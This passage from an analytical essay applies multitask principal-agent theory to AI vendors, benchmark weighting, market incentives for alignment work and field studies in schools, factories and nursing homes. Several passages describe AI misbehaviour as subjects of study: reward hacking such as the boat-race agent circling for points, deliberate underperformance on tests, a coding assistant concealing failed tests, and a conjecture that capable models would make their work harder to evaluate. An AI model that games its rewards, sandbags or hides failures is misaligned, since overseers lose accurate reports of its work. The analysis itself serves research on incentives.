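The plain angle also assumes that all effort is equally costly. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* generalises the index of distortion to other cost functions and finds that the original version depends on the cost function it assumes. If honesty work in the example were four times as costly, the same noiseless score would achieve 74% of the possible surplus instead of 64%, because the ideal mix would contain less honesty work. The same score can therefore be a better guide for one vendor than for another with different costs.

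Distortion probably matters more than noise for the biggest AI vendors, since a large company may care little about the risk that a noisy test score creates. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews a group of "get what you pay for" models that leave out risk aversion.

### What Goodhart's law leaves out

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The gamed case with an unchanged α fits this description. The score rises from 4.0 to 7.2 while the value stays at 3.2, so a buyer who still used the old value per point would overestimate the product's value by 80%.

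The law describes this outcome but does not model the costs of the agent's choices, so it cannot be used to predict how far the measure will degrade or which work will suffer. In the example, gaming costs the vendor as much as honest work. If gaming cost four times as much, the vendor would do a quarter as much of it at the same α. Haupt and colleagues list several practices under the law's name, including selective disclosure of results, test questions that end up in training data, and deliberate underperformance. These practices probably differ in what they cost the vendor and in how much damage they do.

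The law is also too pessimistic if read literally. A score can remain a target indefinitely if its gradient points the same way as value and nobody can game it. Even the distorted score in the example is worth using, because this vendor would do no work under fixed pay.

### How much each benchmark question should count

Combining measures can reduce distortion. If the buyer in the example had a second noiseless score that only honesty work could raise, at one point per unit, it could pay 0.5 per point on the first score and 1.5 on the second. The vendor would then earn 1 per unit of coding work and 2 per unit of honesty work. A benchmark designer faces a larger version of this problem when combining thousands of questions, or items, into one score. Haupt and colleagues derive the weights that would lead an AI laboratory to do the most good.

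In their model, the vector a lists the lab's effort on each activity, such as pretraining or fine-tuning. The matrix A records how much each activity raises each item's score, so the scores are y = Aa + ε, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors ε. The lab's effort costs ½aᵀCa, where C is now a matrix. The designer publishes the weighted sum vᵀy, while society values the items with different weights, w.

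1. The lab maximises its expected score minus its costs and its risk premium, vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − ½rvᵀΣv. More effort on the activities earns Aᵀv and costs Ca at the margin, so the lab chooses a = C⁻¹Aᵀv.
2. The expected item scores are then Aa = AC⁻¹Aᵀv. Writing M for AC⁻¹Aᵀ, the scores are Mv and the lab's cost is ½vᵀMv.
3. The designer maximises the social value of those scores minus the same costs and risk, wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½rvᵀΣv.
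4. Setting the slope to zero gives Mw = (M + rΣ)v, and therefore v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

Haupt and colleagues call the matrix M "improvability". Its entry in row j and column k is how many points item j gains when the weight on item k rises by one. An entry is large if the lab can raise both items' scores through one activity that takes little effort. With a single item, the formula reduces to v* = w × M/(M + rΣ), so the item counts for less than its social value if it is noisy or hard to improve.

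With several items, the best weights can reward an item that society does not value. Suppose that fine-tuning raises items 1 and 2 by one point each, that reinforcement learning raises only item 2 by one point, and that society values only item 1. If the activities are equally costly and rΣ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the best weights are 0.4 on item 1 and 0.2 on item 2. Item 2 gets some weight because rewarding it gives the lab a further reason to do fine-tuning, and spreading the reward over two items with independent errors exposes the lab to less risk.

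If the lab is risk-neutral (r = 0), the formula gives v* = w whenever M is invertible. The designer should then weight each item by its social value and can ignore improvability, because the lab already takes its own costs into account. This result assumes that social welfare consists entirely of item scores, so that the designer can reward everything of value. The assumption fails when a buyer values honesty but cannot test for it, because the benchmark then has no honesty item to weight.

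Haupt and colleagues then audited the items in OLMES, a standard set of language-model tests that includes exam questions, mathematics problems and common-sense puzzles. They estimated a proxy for each of the three components of v* rather than computing v* directly.

The welfare scores are based on a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model matched the test items to work activities. Only about 6% of the matches were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an aid, while 27–29% were to activities where workers wanted little or no AI involvement. Of the 317 items compared, 52 came from mathematics tests. For each of these 52, at least one general-knowledge item was as good or better on both welfare scores and strictly better on one.

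To measure improvability, the paper compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with different amounts of training. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning 35.4%, and pretraining 14.3%. The items best improved by pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those best improved by fine-tuning. Equal weights would therefore encourage a lab to focus on items that respond to fine-tuning. The paper suggests that weights designed with incentives in mind would counteract this, but its formula does not obviously support that. If two unrelated items are equally valuable and equally noisy, the formula gives more weight to the one that is easier to improve.

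Benchmark scores varied across eight training runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting point. After an adjustment for difficulty, this noise was about three times as large on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, as on the exam questions in MMLU. HellaSwag's wrong answers are designed to look plausible to weak models, so small random differences in training may change which answer a model picks.

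The models in the audit are several orders of magnitude smaller than leading commercial ones, and Haupt and colleagues say they cannot tell which way this biases the results. The improvability estimates also exclude items on which the model got worse as training increased, which might have shown whether progress in one area comes at the expense of another. Most importantly for alignment, the welfare measure includes only workers' preferences, and the researchers acknowledge that it omits the effects of unsafe AI on other people. An item that tested honesty would receive weight only if it resembled work that people wanted AI to do.

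### The model as the agent

Distortion and gaming also arise when a vendor trains a model. OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite this case in arguing that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Designers, like people who draft contracts, cannot foresee every circumstance, and they cannot reward what they do not know how to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it does well by its stated reward at the expense of what people wanted, which it can do even if it cannot resist its designers.

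One proposal is to widen the reward, much as a principal might sell the whole firm to the agent. A system that labels photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and advertising revenue, which would fall if its labels insulted people. In Baker's terms, this could align the measure more closely with value, but it would add noise, because one label has little effect on a company's revenue.

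"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a worker paid for each box moved with a robot rewarded only for moving boxes. The worker will still walk around a vase in the way, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, but the robot will knock it over. Similar constraints apply to an AI vendor to some extent, since it can be sued and its employees have consciences. Results about a model in training may therefore overstate how badly a company would behave under the same incentives.

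Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer analogies and a research agenda. Wang and Huang offer a proof, resting on five axioms that they believe no alignment researcher should deny:

1. The quality of a model's work has at least two dimensions.
2. Evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
3. The model's effort responds to evaluation.
4. The model divides a finite budget of effort among the dimensions.
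5. Each tool the model can use adds a dimension of quality, and so does at least some fixed share of the possible pairs of tools.

Wang and Huang's main proposition, which uses the first four, states that the model puts less effort than it should into every dimension that evaluation misses, and that this leaves the principal worse off. They conclude that reward hacking, their term for scoring well without meeting the principal's objectives, is a structural equilibrium rather than a bug that engineers could fix. They also propose an index of how far each dimension is over- or under-rewarded, which a designer could compute before release. For example, if a reward rises with the length of an answer, the index predicts that the model will pad its answers.

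### What the proof assumes

The proof needs more than the axioms. Wang and Huang add an assumption about what the model maximises, in which a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's real goals, drives its behaviour. The model gives each dimension this much weight:

- if evaluation covers the dimension, λ × (its weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (its true value);
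- if evaluation misses it, (1 − λ) × (its true value).

The dimensions that evaluation misses thus start with the lowest weight relative to their true value. The proof then correctly shows that a model with a limited budget puts too little effort into them. But the result depends on the assumption that good behaviour under evaluation does not carry over to unevaluated work. If training a model to be honest on questions that people check also increased the weight it gives to honesty on questions that nobody checks, the second formula would be wrong. Whether this happens is an empirical question. Wang and Huang allow that effort on one dimension may improve another, but argue that this would weaken the distortion without removing it.

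The total budget of effort is also fixed under the axioms, so any effort spent on one dimension is taken from another. This builds in the competition between tasks that the argument about AI vendors has to establish. A fixed budget is plausible for a model writing one answer under a length limit, but less so for a vendor, whose budget is finite at any moment but can grow because the vendor can raise money and hire staff when its rewards increase.

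Wang and Huang state in their second proposition that the problem grows as models gain tools. If every pair of tools matters, 10 tools create 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create 5,050. A vendor that ran five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions but only 500 of the 5,050. The fall in coverage follows from assuming that dimensions grow roughly as the square of the number of tools while spending on evaluation grows more slowly. Wang and Huang defend the second assumption by arguing that no company can let evaluation budgets grow quadratically for long.

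They then cite their first proposition to claim that distortion increases as coverage falls. The proposition shows only that some distortion exists, and a simple case contradicts the claim. Suppose all dimensions have the same true value, quality rises with the square root of effort, λ is one half, and evaluation covers one dimension and rewards it at its true value. The principal then loses 5.1% of the achievable value with two dimensions, 5.7% with three, and only 0.5% with 100. With 100 dimensions, 99 have the same reduced weight, so the model divides its effort among them correctly, and the one favoured dimension takes little from each. A much larger reward on that dimension would do more harm, but the proposition does not assume one.

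Wang and Huang also consider whether a single evaluator could judge a model's work as a whole. They reply that a single score steers the model in only one direction, however many dimensions there are. Baker's picture shows that this reply is insufficient, because one direction is enough if it is the direction of value. The difficulty is building a score that points that way, and we cannot tell from the number of scores whether anyone has done so.

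Wang and Huang predict that giving a model more tools will make it do worse on the aspects of quality that nobody evaluates, but they leave testing this to future work. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable model would put effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

Writers on AI risk have disagreed about how far agency theory applies to AI agents. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems. The economist Robin Hanson thought this required far larger agency rents, the gains an agent makes from imperfect monitoring, than economists' models support. Christiano answered that ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems accumulated them over time. Others doubted that existing models could settle the matter, since small changes in assumptions change their results and they seldom include an agent more capable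 than its principal. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but the designers of the boat race did not know this. Some writers expected courts and police to be unable to enforce contracts against very capable AI. Others replied that an AI system's "contract" is the motivation its designers give it, which needs no court.

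## What changes when a market sets the reward

In the 1991 model, one principal chooses α and takes account of the unmeasured work that a higher α displaces. An AI vendor has many customers, and none of them chooses α. They only choose which model to use, and the vendor's reward for a higher score is the profit it gains when some of those choices change:

α = profit per customer × customers gained per extra point

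Suppose two vendors have equal scores and half a million customers each, and each customer brings in $100 of profit a year. Customers hesitate to switch because they know their model's quirks or have built software around it. The lead a rival would need to win them over varies from customer to customer, spread evenly between zero and 10 points. One extra point then wins a tenth of the rival's customers, or 50,000, so α is $5 million a year.

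Easier switching raises α. If a lead of 5 points were enough to move everyone, one extra point would win 100,000 customers and earn $10 million. α is also higher when rivals are close. In the first case, a vendor that already leads by 10 points has every customer, so another point wins nobody, and a vendor 15 points behind wouldn't win anyone with one more point either.

In the worked example, α = 1 means that the vendor earns exactly what a unit of measured work is worth to its buyers. If a point is worth $10 a year to each of the vendor's half million customers, it is worth $5 million a year in total, so α = 1 when the vendor earns $5 million a year per point.

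| Lead that moves every customer | Customers gained per point | Profit per point | α | Alignment work | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25,000 | $2.5 million | 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 10 points | 50,000 | $5 million | 1 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 5 points | 100,000 | $10 million | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A single principal would choose 0.5, but this market reaches that value only if switching happens to be hard enough. At α = 2, the vendor does no alignment work, and the cost of its measured work equals the whole benefit.

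The table keeps profit at $100 per customer, but easy switching also makes it harder to charge high prices. A vendor that raises its price by $10 loses as many customers as if its score had fallen by a point, so a vendor that gains a point could charge each customer $10 more without losing any, provided its rival's price stayed the same. If both vendors set their most profitable prices, they earn $200 per customer in the first row, $100 in the second and $50 in the third, and α is 1 in all three. Easy switching therefore pushes α above 1 only if vendors hold their prices fixed and compete on scores. Even with flexible prices, α is twice the best incentive in the worked example.

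A customer who understood this could do little about it. If she ignored scores, α would barely change, and she might get a worse model. The principal in the 1991 model gets the full benefit of the alignment work that a weaker incentive protects, but this customer would share that benefit with half a million others.

### Rewards that come through reputation

A good score can also benefit the vendor later, even without a contract that rewards it, by persuading customers that the vendor's next model will be good. Economists call such rewards reputational incentives, or career concerns when the agent is an employee trying to impress future employers.

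Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2007), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms, and Governments*, combine multitask theory with the career-concerns approach of Holmström (1999) and Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999). Their agent is a teacher whose ability nobody knows, including the teacher. Parents pay her before they see any results, then use her pupil's test score to revise their opinion of her ability and compete to hire her for a second period. The score depends on her ability, her real teaching, her drilling for the test, and luck.

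Each extra point raises the parents' estimate of her ability by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of their initial beliefs about her ability and σ² is the variance of the noise in the score. If v is 4 and σ² is 1, the estimate rises by 0.8. Competing parents pay the full value of the ability they expect, so her wage next period also rises by 0.8. If she values that money at 90% of today's, her incentive strength is α = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

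In equilibrium, parents know how much drilling goes on and allow for it when they read the score, so it doesn't mislead them. But a teacher who stopped drilling would look less able than she is, so she continues.

This incentive is too strong if the test is easy enough to manipulate. Let g units of real teaching raise both learning and the score by 2√g, and let b units of drilling raise only the score, by 2γ√b. The teacher then chooses g = α² and b = γ²α². The value of the teaching minus the cost of both efforts is 2α − (1 + γ²)α², which is largest at α = 1/(1 + γ²). If drilling is half as effective as teaching at raising the score (γ = 0.5), the best α is 0.8, and a reputational incentive of 0.72 is slightly too weak. If it is equally effective (γ = 1), the best α is 0.5, and the same incentive is too strong.

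Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general. Below it, their result resembles Holmström's, in which concern for reputation usually motivates too little effort from people who discount the future. Above it, competition makes the incentive too strong. A market in which each teacher works alone cannot weaken that incentive, but schools and governments sometimes can. Above the threshold, a less noisy score makes the problem worse because parents give it more weight. By the same reasoning, if a benchmark is easy to game, running it more times to reduce the noise could increase vendors' incentive to game it.

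The harm in this model is effort wasted on drilling. Teaching and drilling have separate costs, so a stronger incentive increases both. The model supports the claim that competition can make α too high, but it does not show that a high α reduces alignment work. That conclusion still requires alignment work and the work buyers can measure to compete for the vendor's effort.

### Competition for employees

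Vendors also compete for staff, which can strengthen incentives inside the company. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, model employers who compete for workers. Each worker does one task the employer can measure and another that depends on the worker's conscience, such as avoiding excessive risks or helping colleagues.

The worked example fits this model if the principal is an employer and the agent a worker. Suppose able workers produce half a unit more measured output than less able workers for the same effort. If employers could recognise ability, they would all pay a bonus of 0.5 per unit, and competition would raise only fixed pay. If they can't, an employer who offers high fixed pay to attract able workers will attract less able ones too. A high bonus appeals more to able workers because they expect to produce more. Employers therefore raise the bonus in the contract meant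 for able workers until less able workers no longer want it.

In the example, that happens at a bonus of 0.84. An able worker's unmeasured work falls from 0.73 to 0.50 units, and the surplus falls from 1.13 to 1.05. This outcome is stable if at least about half the workers are the less able type. Each employer would prefer a lower bonus if its competitors also lowered theirs, but an employer that lowered its bonus alone would lose its best workers.

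The effect of competition depends on what employers cannot see. Bénabou and Tirole find that competition either helps or makes no difference if workers are equally able but differ in how much they care about the unmeasured task. When ability is hidden, a lack of competition also reduces welfare, because a single employer sets the bonus too low for less able workers in order to avoid overpaying able ones. Total welfare therefore rises and then falls as competition increases.

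Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence from banking that competition changes the form of pay. After two episodes of deregulation in the United States, executives received more variable pay and less fixed pay. Whether the same happens at AI companies depends partly on how well they can judge researchers before hiring them. A public record of papers and released models would make ability easier to judge and weaken the mechanism. A vendor whose applicants differ mainly in how much they care about safety would be closer to the case in which competition does no harm.

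### When hidden effort does no damage

In some models, the buyer loses nothing by being unable to see alignment effort. In *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, Yoo and Giannetti model a user who hires a developer to build an ethically aligned AI system. The user cannot see whether the developer chooses high or low alignment effort, but both can see the benefit the system eventually brings.

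If the developer doesn't mind risk, the user can let it keep the entire benefit in return for a fixed payment. Suppose high effort brings an average benefit of 10 and costs the developer 4, while low effort brings 7 and costs 2. Before the fixed payment, the developer nets 6 from high effort and 5 from low effort, so it works hard. If the developer could earn 1 elsewhere, the user can charge it 5, as much as the user would gain if effort were visible.

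The developer here is the residual claimant, and the arrangement works because the observed benefit includes everything the user values. A second task causes trouble only when its results don't appear in that benefit. In the worked example, a vendor that kept only the value of its measured work would face α = 1 and do 0.40 units of alignment work, compared with an ideal of 1.73. Yoo and Giannetti's result therefore applies to an AI tool whose effects a buyer can add up at the end of the year, but not when some errors are never discovered.

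### When buyers can see safety

Competition between an AI vendor's customers can also favour safety. These customers might be travel agencies that use the same model to run their chatbots. Tsoy finds that such firms generally invest more in the model's safety when they compete than they would if they chose their investments to maximise the industry's total profit.

The vendor first decides how much data to collect for safety training. The firms see the result and bargain with the vendor over fees. Each firm can then add its own safety training before competing for consumers. Consumers ignore safety, but accidents cost a firm money through fines or a damaged reputation. A firm with fewer accidents therefore has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

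A firm gains when it takes a sale from a rival, but the industry as a whole does not, so competing firms invest more than the industry would choose. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one firm's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. If the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, each firm aims for about 1.5 times as much data as the industry would choose. That is still less than would be best for firms and consumers together. Firms exceed that level only if there are more of them or their products are more similar.

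Adding a competitor does not always make AI safer, because it reduces each firm's profits and, with them, the firm's willingness to pay for safety. In Tsoy's model, the total investment behind each product falls at first as the number of firms grows. It rises again only once there are enough firms that the vendor, whose own investment benefits all of them, invests more than each firm would choose to.

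Competition between vendors has less effect in this model. In an extension with several vendors, a firm can lower its fee by threatening to switch, but the threat does not change the vendor's safety investment, because the vendor still receives the same share of each improvement. That share may be too small. For example, if the firms also do their own safety training and the usefulness of the vendor's data to them is proportional to the square root of its amount, a vendor that has half the bargaining power and charges subscription fees collects a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profits.

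The result differs from that of the multitask argument largely because the firms can see how much safety data the vendor has collected. If they could not, the fee would depend on how much they expected. Extra data would then cost the vendor money and, under Tsoy's approximations, earn it nothing, so the vendor would collect none beyond the baseline. The firms would still do their own safety training, since they would still pay for accidents.

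Tsoy's vendor also has no other task, so competition cannot draw its effort away from safety. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, competition strengthens the incentive to raise test scores because parents respond to them, whereas Tsoy's firms respond to accident costs, and competition strengthens their incentive to reduce those costs. The two results are compatible. Which one applies to a given AI market depends on whether its buyers can recognise safety and suffer from its absence.

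### Harm to people who are not buyers

A buyer who can see everything about a model may still not pay for an alignment property, because its absence harms someone else. Bengio and colleagues give the example of non-consensual intimate imagery, where the user gets the image they asked for and the person harmed is not a customer. They call this a market failure, in which the cost of developing a product does not reflect its full cost to society.

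Hidden quality is a different problem from harm to other people. A company that uses a coding assistant suffers the consequences itself when the assistant conceals failed tests, and it would pay for honesty if it could recognise it. Better information would help this company, but it would not persuade someone creating an abusive image to want a model that refuses. It might even send that user to the vendor with the weakest safeguards.

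Suppose that in the worked example all the value of alignment work goes to third parties. Even with complete information, a single buyer who set α would then count the displaced alignment work as worth nothing. The formula would give α = 1 instead of 0.5, so the buyer would pay the full value of measured performance. The 1991 model's case for weaker incentives assumes that the principal values the work that a strong incentive displaces.

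Some harms fall between these cases. In Tsoy's main model, an accident at a travel agency may harm consumers who did not consider that risk when they bought. Tsoy shows that counting this harm may not justify more spending on safety. Safer models lower the firms' costs, so the firms sell more, and any harm that safety training cannot prevent grows with sales. More safety spending is justified when training can prevent most of the harm.

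### The vendor's stake in its own reputation

A natural objection is that an AI vendor already has a reason to do alignment work that no buyer can check today, because it owns its reputation. It hopes to sell models for years, and a scandal over dishonest or disobedient models would drive customers away.

The objection has some merit. Suppose that after three years customers trace 30% of the harm from missing alignment work to the vendor, and then pay less by the full amount of that harm. If the vendor values next year's money at 90% of this year's, it earns 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 0.22, for each unit of alignment work. In the worked example with α = 1, this raises alignment work from 0.40 to 0.69 units and the surplus from 0.96 to 1.22. Without any reputational reward for alignment, even the best choice of α yields a smaller surplus. If customers immediately traced all the harm to the vendor,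 it would do the ideal amount of both kinds of work.

The reward therefore depends on how often and how soon people discover the harm, and on whether they connect it to the vendor. Bengio and colleagues note that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Several companies may also share responsibility for one failure, since one develops the model, another builds an application on it, and a third uses that application. A customer who receives bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot may blame the agency and never learn which vendor made the model.

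Caring about the long run can also strengthen the incentive to raise scores. If customers rarely switch, a vendor that wins them this year will profit from them for years, and a patient vendor values those later profits more than an impatient one does. Bengio and colleagues point out that delaying a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That loss may also matter more to a patient vendor.

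Ownership does not protect a company from these pressures. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a school that publishes only the average score of all its teachers. Each teacher then has less reason to drill, because one teacher's drilling has little effect on the average. But the school's owner still profits when the average rises. An owner who can see which teachers raised it will want to reward them privately, and the pressure to drill returns. The school can commit to weak incentives only if the owner does not know too much about each teacher's results. An AI vendor that tracks how much each team adds to a benchmark score is in the same position as an owner who can see each teacher's results.

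## Tests of the theory in schools, factories and nursing homes

To test the multitask argument, researchers must measure work that the principal does not reward, and preferably work that the principal cannot see. They have compared published with unpublished quality scores, hired secret inspectors and given pupils extra exams. The results vary. Nursing homes and some factory workers did worse at unrewarded work when the reward for other work rose. Teachers in Kenya did about as much unrewarded work as before, and pupils in India did better even in subjects for which their teachers earned no bonus.

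### Report cards for nursing homes

In 2002, the US agency that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid launched a website of quality scores for nursing homes. The nursing home market is the closest parallel to the market for AI models, because families choose a home without negotiating any bonus and the published scores cover only part of the care residents receive.

In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that after public report cards for nursing homes were introduced, scores improved on the dimensions of care the cards covered and worsened on the others. Demand also became sensitive to changes in the published measures, which gave homes a commercial reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they devoted to quality, so monitoring those resources alone would not have revealed the decline. This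 suggests that homes redirected effort rather than simply saving money.

The policy was not an experiment, so other changes in the industry might have contributed. But a general trend in care would be unlikely to move reported and unreported scores in opposite directions.

A second study of the same policy, *Does Information Matter*, reached a different conclusion. It used data from 1999 to 2005 and relied on some states having piloted the report cards before the rest. It found that the report cards generally had no relation to quality or demand, although homes facing more competition improved more than others. Gains in reported care and losses in unreported care could offset each other in average quality, but that would not explain why the two studies disagree about demand. The result on competition fits the idea that α is higher where customers can easily go elsewhere. In many places, the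 report cards may have rewarded homes too weakly to divert much effort.

Managers also differed in how seriously they took the scores. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* describes a 2004 survey of administrators, just under half of whom replied. Of those who replied, 80% had looked at their home's first report card, but what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. The same paper cites studies in which homes improved on measures such as pain and the use of physical restraints, largely because they took steps to provide better care, so gaming cannot account for all of the improvement in published scores.

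*Quality Reporting and Private Prices* (2014) found that a later five-star rating led top-ranked nursing homes to raise their prices for private customers by 3.0 to 7.2% more than bottom-ranked ones, which gives some idea of how much the market rewards a high rating.

Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, found that nonprofit nursing homes, despite their charitable mission, responded to disclosure as strongly as for-profit ones. Both improved on disclosed dimensions and declined on less disclosed ones. However, Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012), in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information*, found that for-profit homes in Minnesota provided lower quality on several dimensions, especially those that residents and families observe less.

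These findings are compatible because Ben-Ner and colleagues compared levels of quality while Lu compared changes. Likewise, a vendor that cared more about alignment would put more effort into it at any given α but could still cut back when α rose. But nonprofit status is only a rough sign of how much a home's managers and staff care.

### Output bonuses in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran an experiment in which the employer could barely observe the unrewarded work. The 126 workers, in five factories in Fujian, China, did simple jobs such as packing alarms and fitting parts into clock modules. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected no more than 5% of the items and kept no record of who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced each defect to a worker.

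A session usually lasted three days. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit they produced above an hourly target. The others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard, and the two groups swapped in the next round. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2%. The average defect rate was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. After allowing for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4%.

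That estimate is less certain than the one for output. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the size of this number did not affect their findings and that using the plain defect rate gave qualitatively the same results. But the relative difference between the simple averages, 1.2% and 1.6%, is much smaller than 72%, and the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

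Workers might also make more mistakes when they hurry, even if they care as much as before. The encouraging letter partly tests this, because it raised output by 9.4% over the baseline with no significant increase in defects after adjusting for differences between workers. But the bonus sped up the work much more, so hurry could still explain part of the damage. Hong and colleagues point out that the theory predicts the same trade-off whether speed makes care harder for the worker or directly lowers product quality.

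The effect depended on how the factories already paid their workers. The bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0% among workers on a flat hourly wage. Among those already on piece rates, it raised output by only 3.7% and did not significantly change the defect rate. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) later published a version under the same title, which also finds a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

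The researchers suggest that the bonus made little difference to piece-rate workers because they were already producing close to their limit. Piece rates may still have harmed quality by making workers less careful long before the experiment began, and an experiment that adds a bonus cannot detect that earlier loss. The comparison between the two groups is also weaker evidence than the test of the bonus itself, because the factories chose the form of base pay and the groups did different jobs.

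Because defects remained rare, workers produced more defect-free output with the bonus than without it. The experiment did not measure the cost of a defect, so it is unclear whether the factory gained. It also covered only a few days of supporting work, so it cannot show what would happen once customers began returning faulty goods.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a charity's programme in western Kenya that gave teachers prizes such as suits and tea sets for their pupils' results in government exams. The researchers randomly chose 50 of 100 schools to take part for two years. Prizes were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary and depended on the average result of the whole school. The formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed an exam, to stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away.

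By the second year, schools in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the comparison schools. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. About two-thirds of the schools' gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exams, and the rest came from higher scores. On separate exams that did not count towards a prize, the estimated effect was close to zero.

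Teachers responded narrowly to the formula. They held more test-preparation sessions, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time, and the programme did not reduce the number of pupils who dropped out. In a survey, 75% of the teachers said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between the two groups of schools.

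This looks more like a distorted and partly gamed measure than like the crowding out in the 1991 model. Some of the extra effort was of doubtful value, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that other teaching got worse, possibly because the preparation sessions took place outside normal school hours.

Scores rose on the prize exams and not on the others, but the difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in wider learning. The programme was also temporary, which gave teachers little reason to put effort into learning that would take years to show up in exam results.

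### Bonuses for teachers in India

A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh found benefits beyond the rewarded subjects. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly divided 300 government primary schools into three equal groups. In the first group, each teacher could earn a bonus based on the progress of their own pupils. In the second, all teachers at a school could earn a bonus based on the school's average progress. The third group received no bonus. The bonus rose linearly with improvement in mathematics and language, above a threshold in the first year, and averaged around 3% of a typical teacher's annual pay.

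After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. One teacher usually taught every subject to a class, so teachers could easily have put more effort into mathematics and language at the expense of the other subjects.

To find out why it did not, Muralidharan and Sundararaman calculated how far each pupil's mathematics and language scores exceeded what the pupil's earlier results and background predicted. Pupils with larger unexpected gains, particularly in language, tended to do better in science and social studies too. Once the researchers accounted for those gains, attending a bonus school made almost no further difference. They concluded that the schools taught science and social studies much as before, and that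 pupils who read better learned more from the same lessons.

One estimate suggests that teachers may have diverted some effort from science. In the second year, science scores in the bonus schools were about 0.05 standard deviations lower than expected from the pupils' progress in mathematics and language. This result is only weakly significant, and the benefit from better reading outweighed the shortfall.

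The gains lasted in schools that paid individual bonuses. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, followed the experiment for five years. A lottery decided which half of the bonus schools would continue after the third year. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses finished 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.30 ahead in social studies. School-wide bonuses had smaller effects, which were not significant for pupils who spent all five years under them.

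Teachers in India also had room to work harder without neglecting other parts of the job. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a national study in which a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and less than half were teaching. The bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers taught more actively when they were present. In a multitask model, incentive pay is more attractive when effort starts low, because the gain from more total effort is more likely to exceed the loss from dividing it less well among tasks.

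Kenyan teachers had similar slack, so slack cannot explain the difference between the two countries. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a weak reward shared across a school may encourage easy ways of raising scores, while a stronger individual reward may make real teaching worthwhile. They also say that pupils in India may only have become better at taking tests. But pupils in the bonus schools also did better on questions that required a written answer and on those designed to test understanding.

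The Indian trial is a limited test of the argument about AI vendors, because the researchers also tested pupils in the unrewarded subjects, science and social studies, and in the second year schools knew about these tests in advance. The trial did not measure qualities such as curiosity, which opponents of test-based pay feared teachers would neglect.

### Doctors, referees and other workers

Hong and colleagues also reviewed earlier tests of the theory and found mixed results, with mostly small trade-offs. One of these studies, Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), found that paying for performance had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care in American health maintenance organisations. This is weak evidence against diversion, because the rewarded work did not increase and so the study could not test whether more of it would displace other work. The same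 problem affects two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which bonuses for teachers failed to improve pupils' results.

Other studies found that the rewarded work increased without a fall in quality, but the employer could often observe quality. In a study of workers who fitted car windscreens for a piece rate, anyone who did the job badly had to redo it at their own expense. Hossain and List (2012) ran an experiment in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks where managers could observe the quality of the work, and found that a bonus for output did not increase defects.

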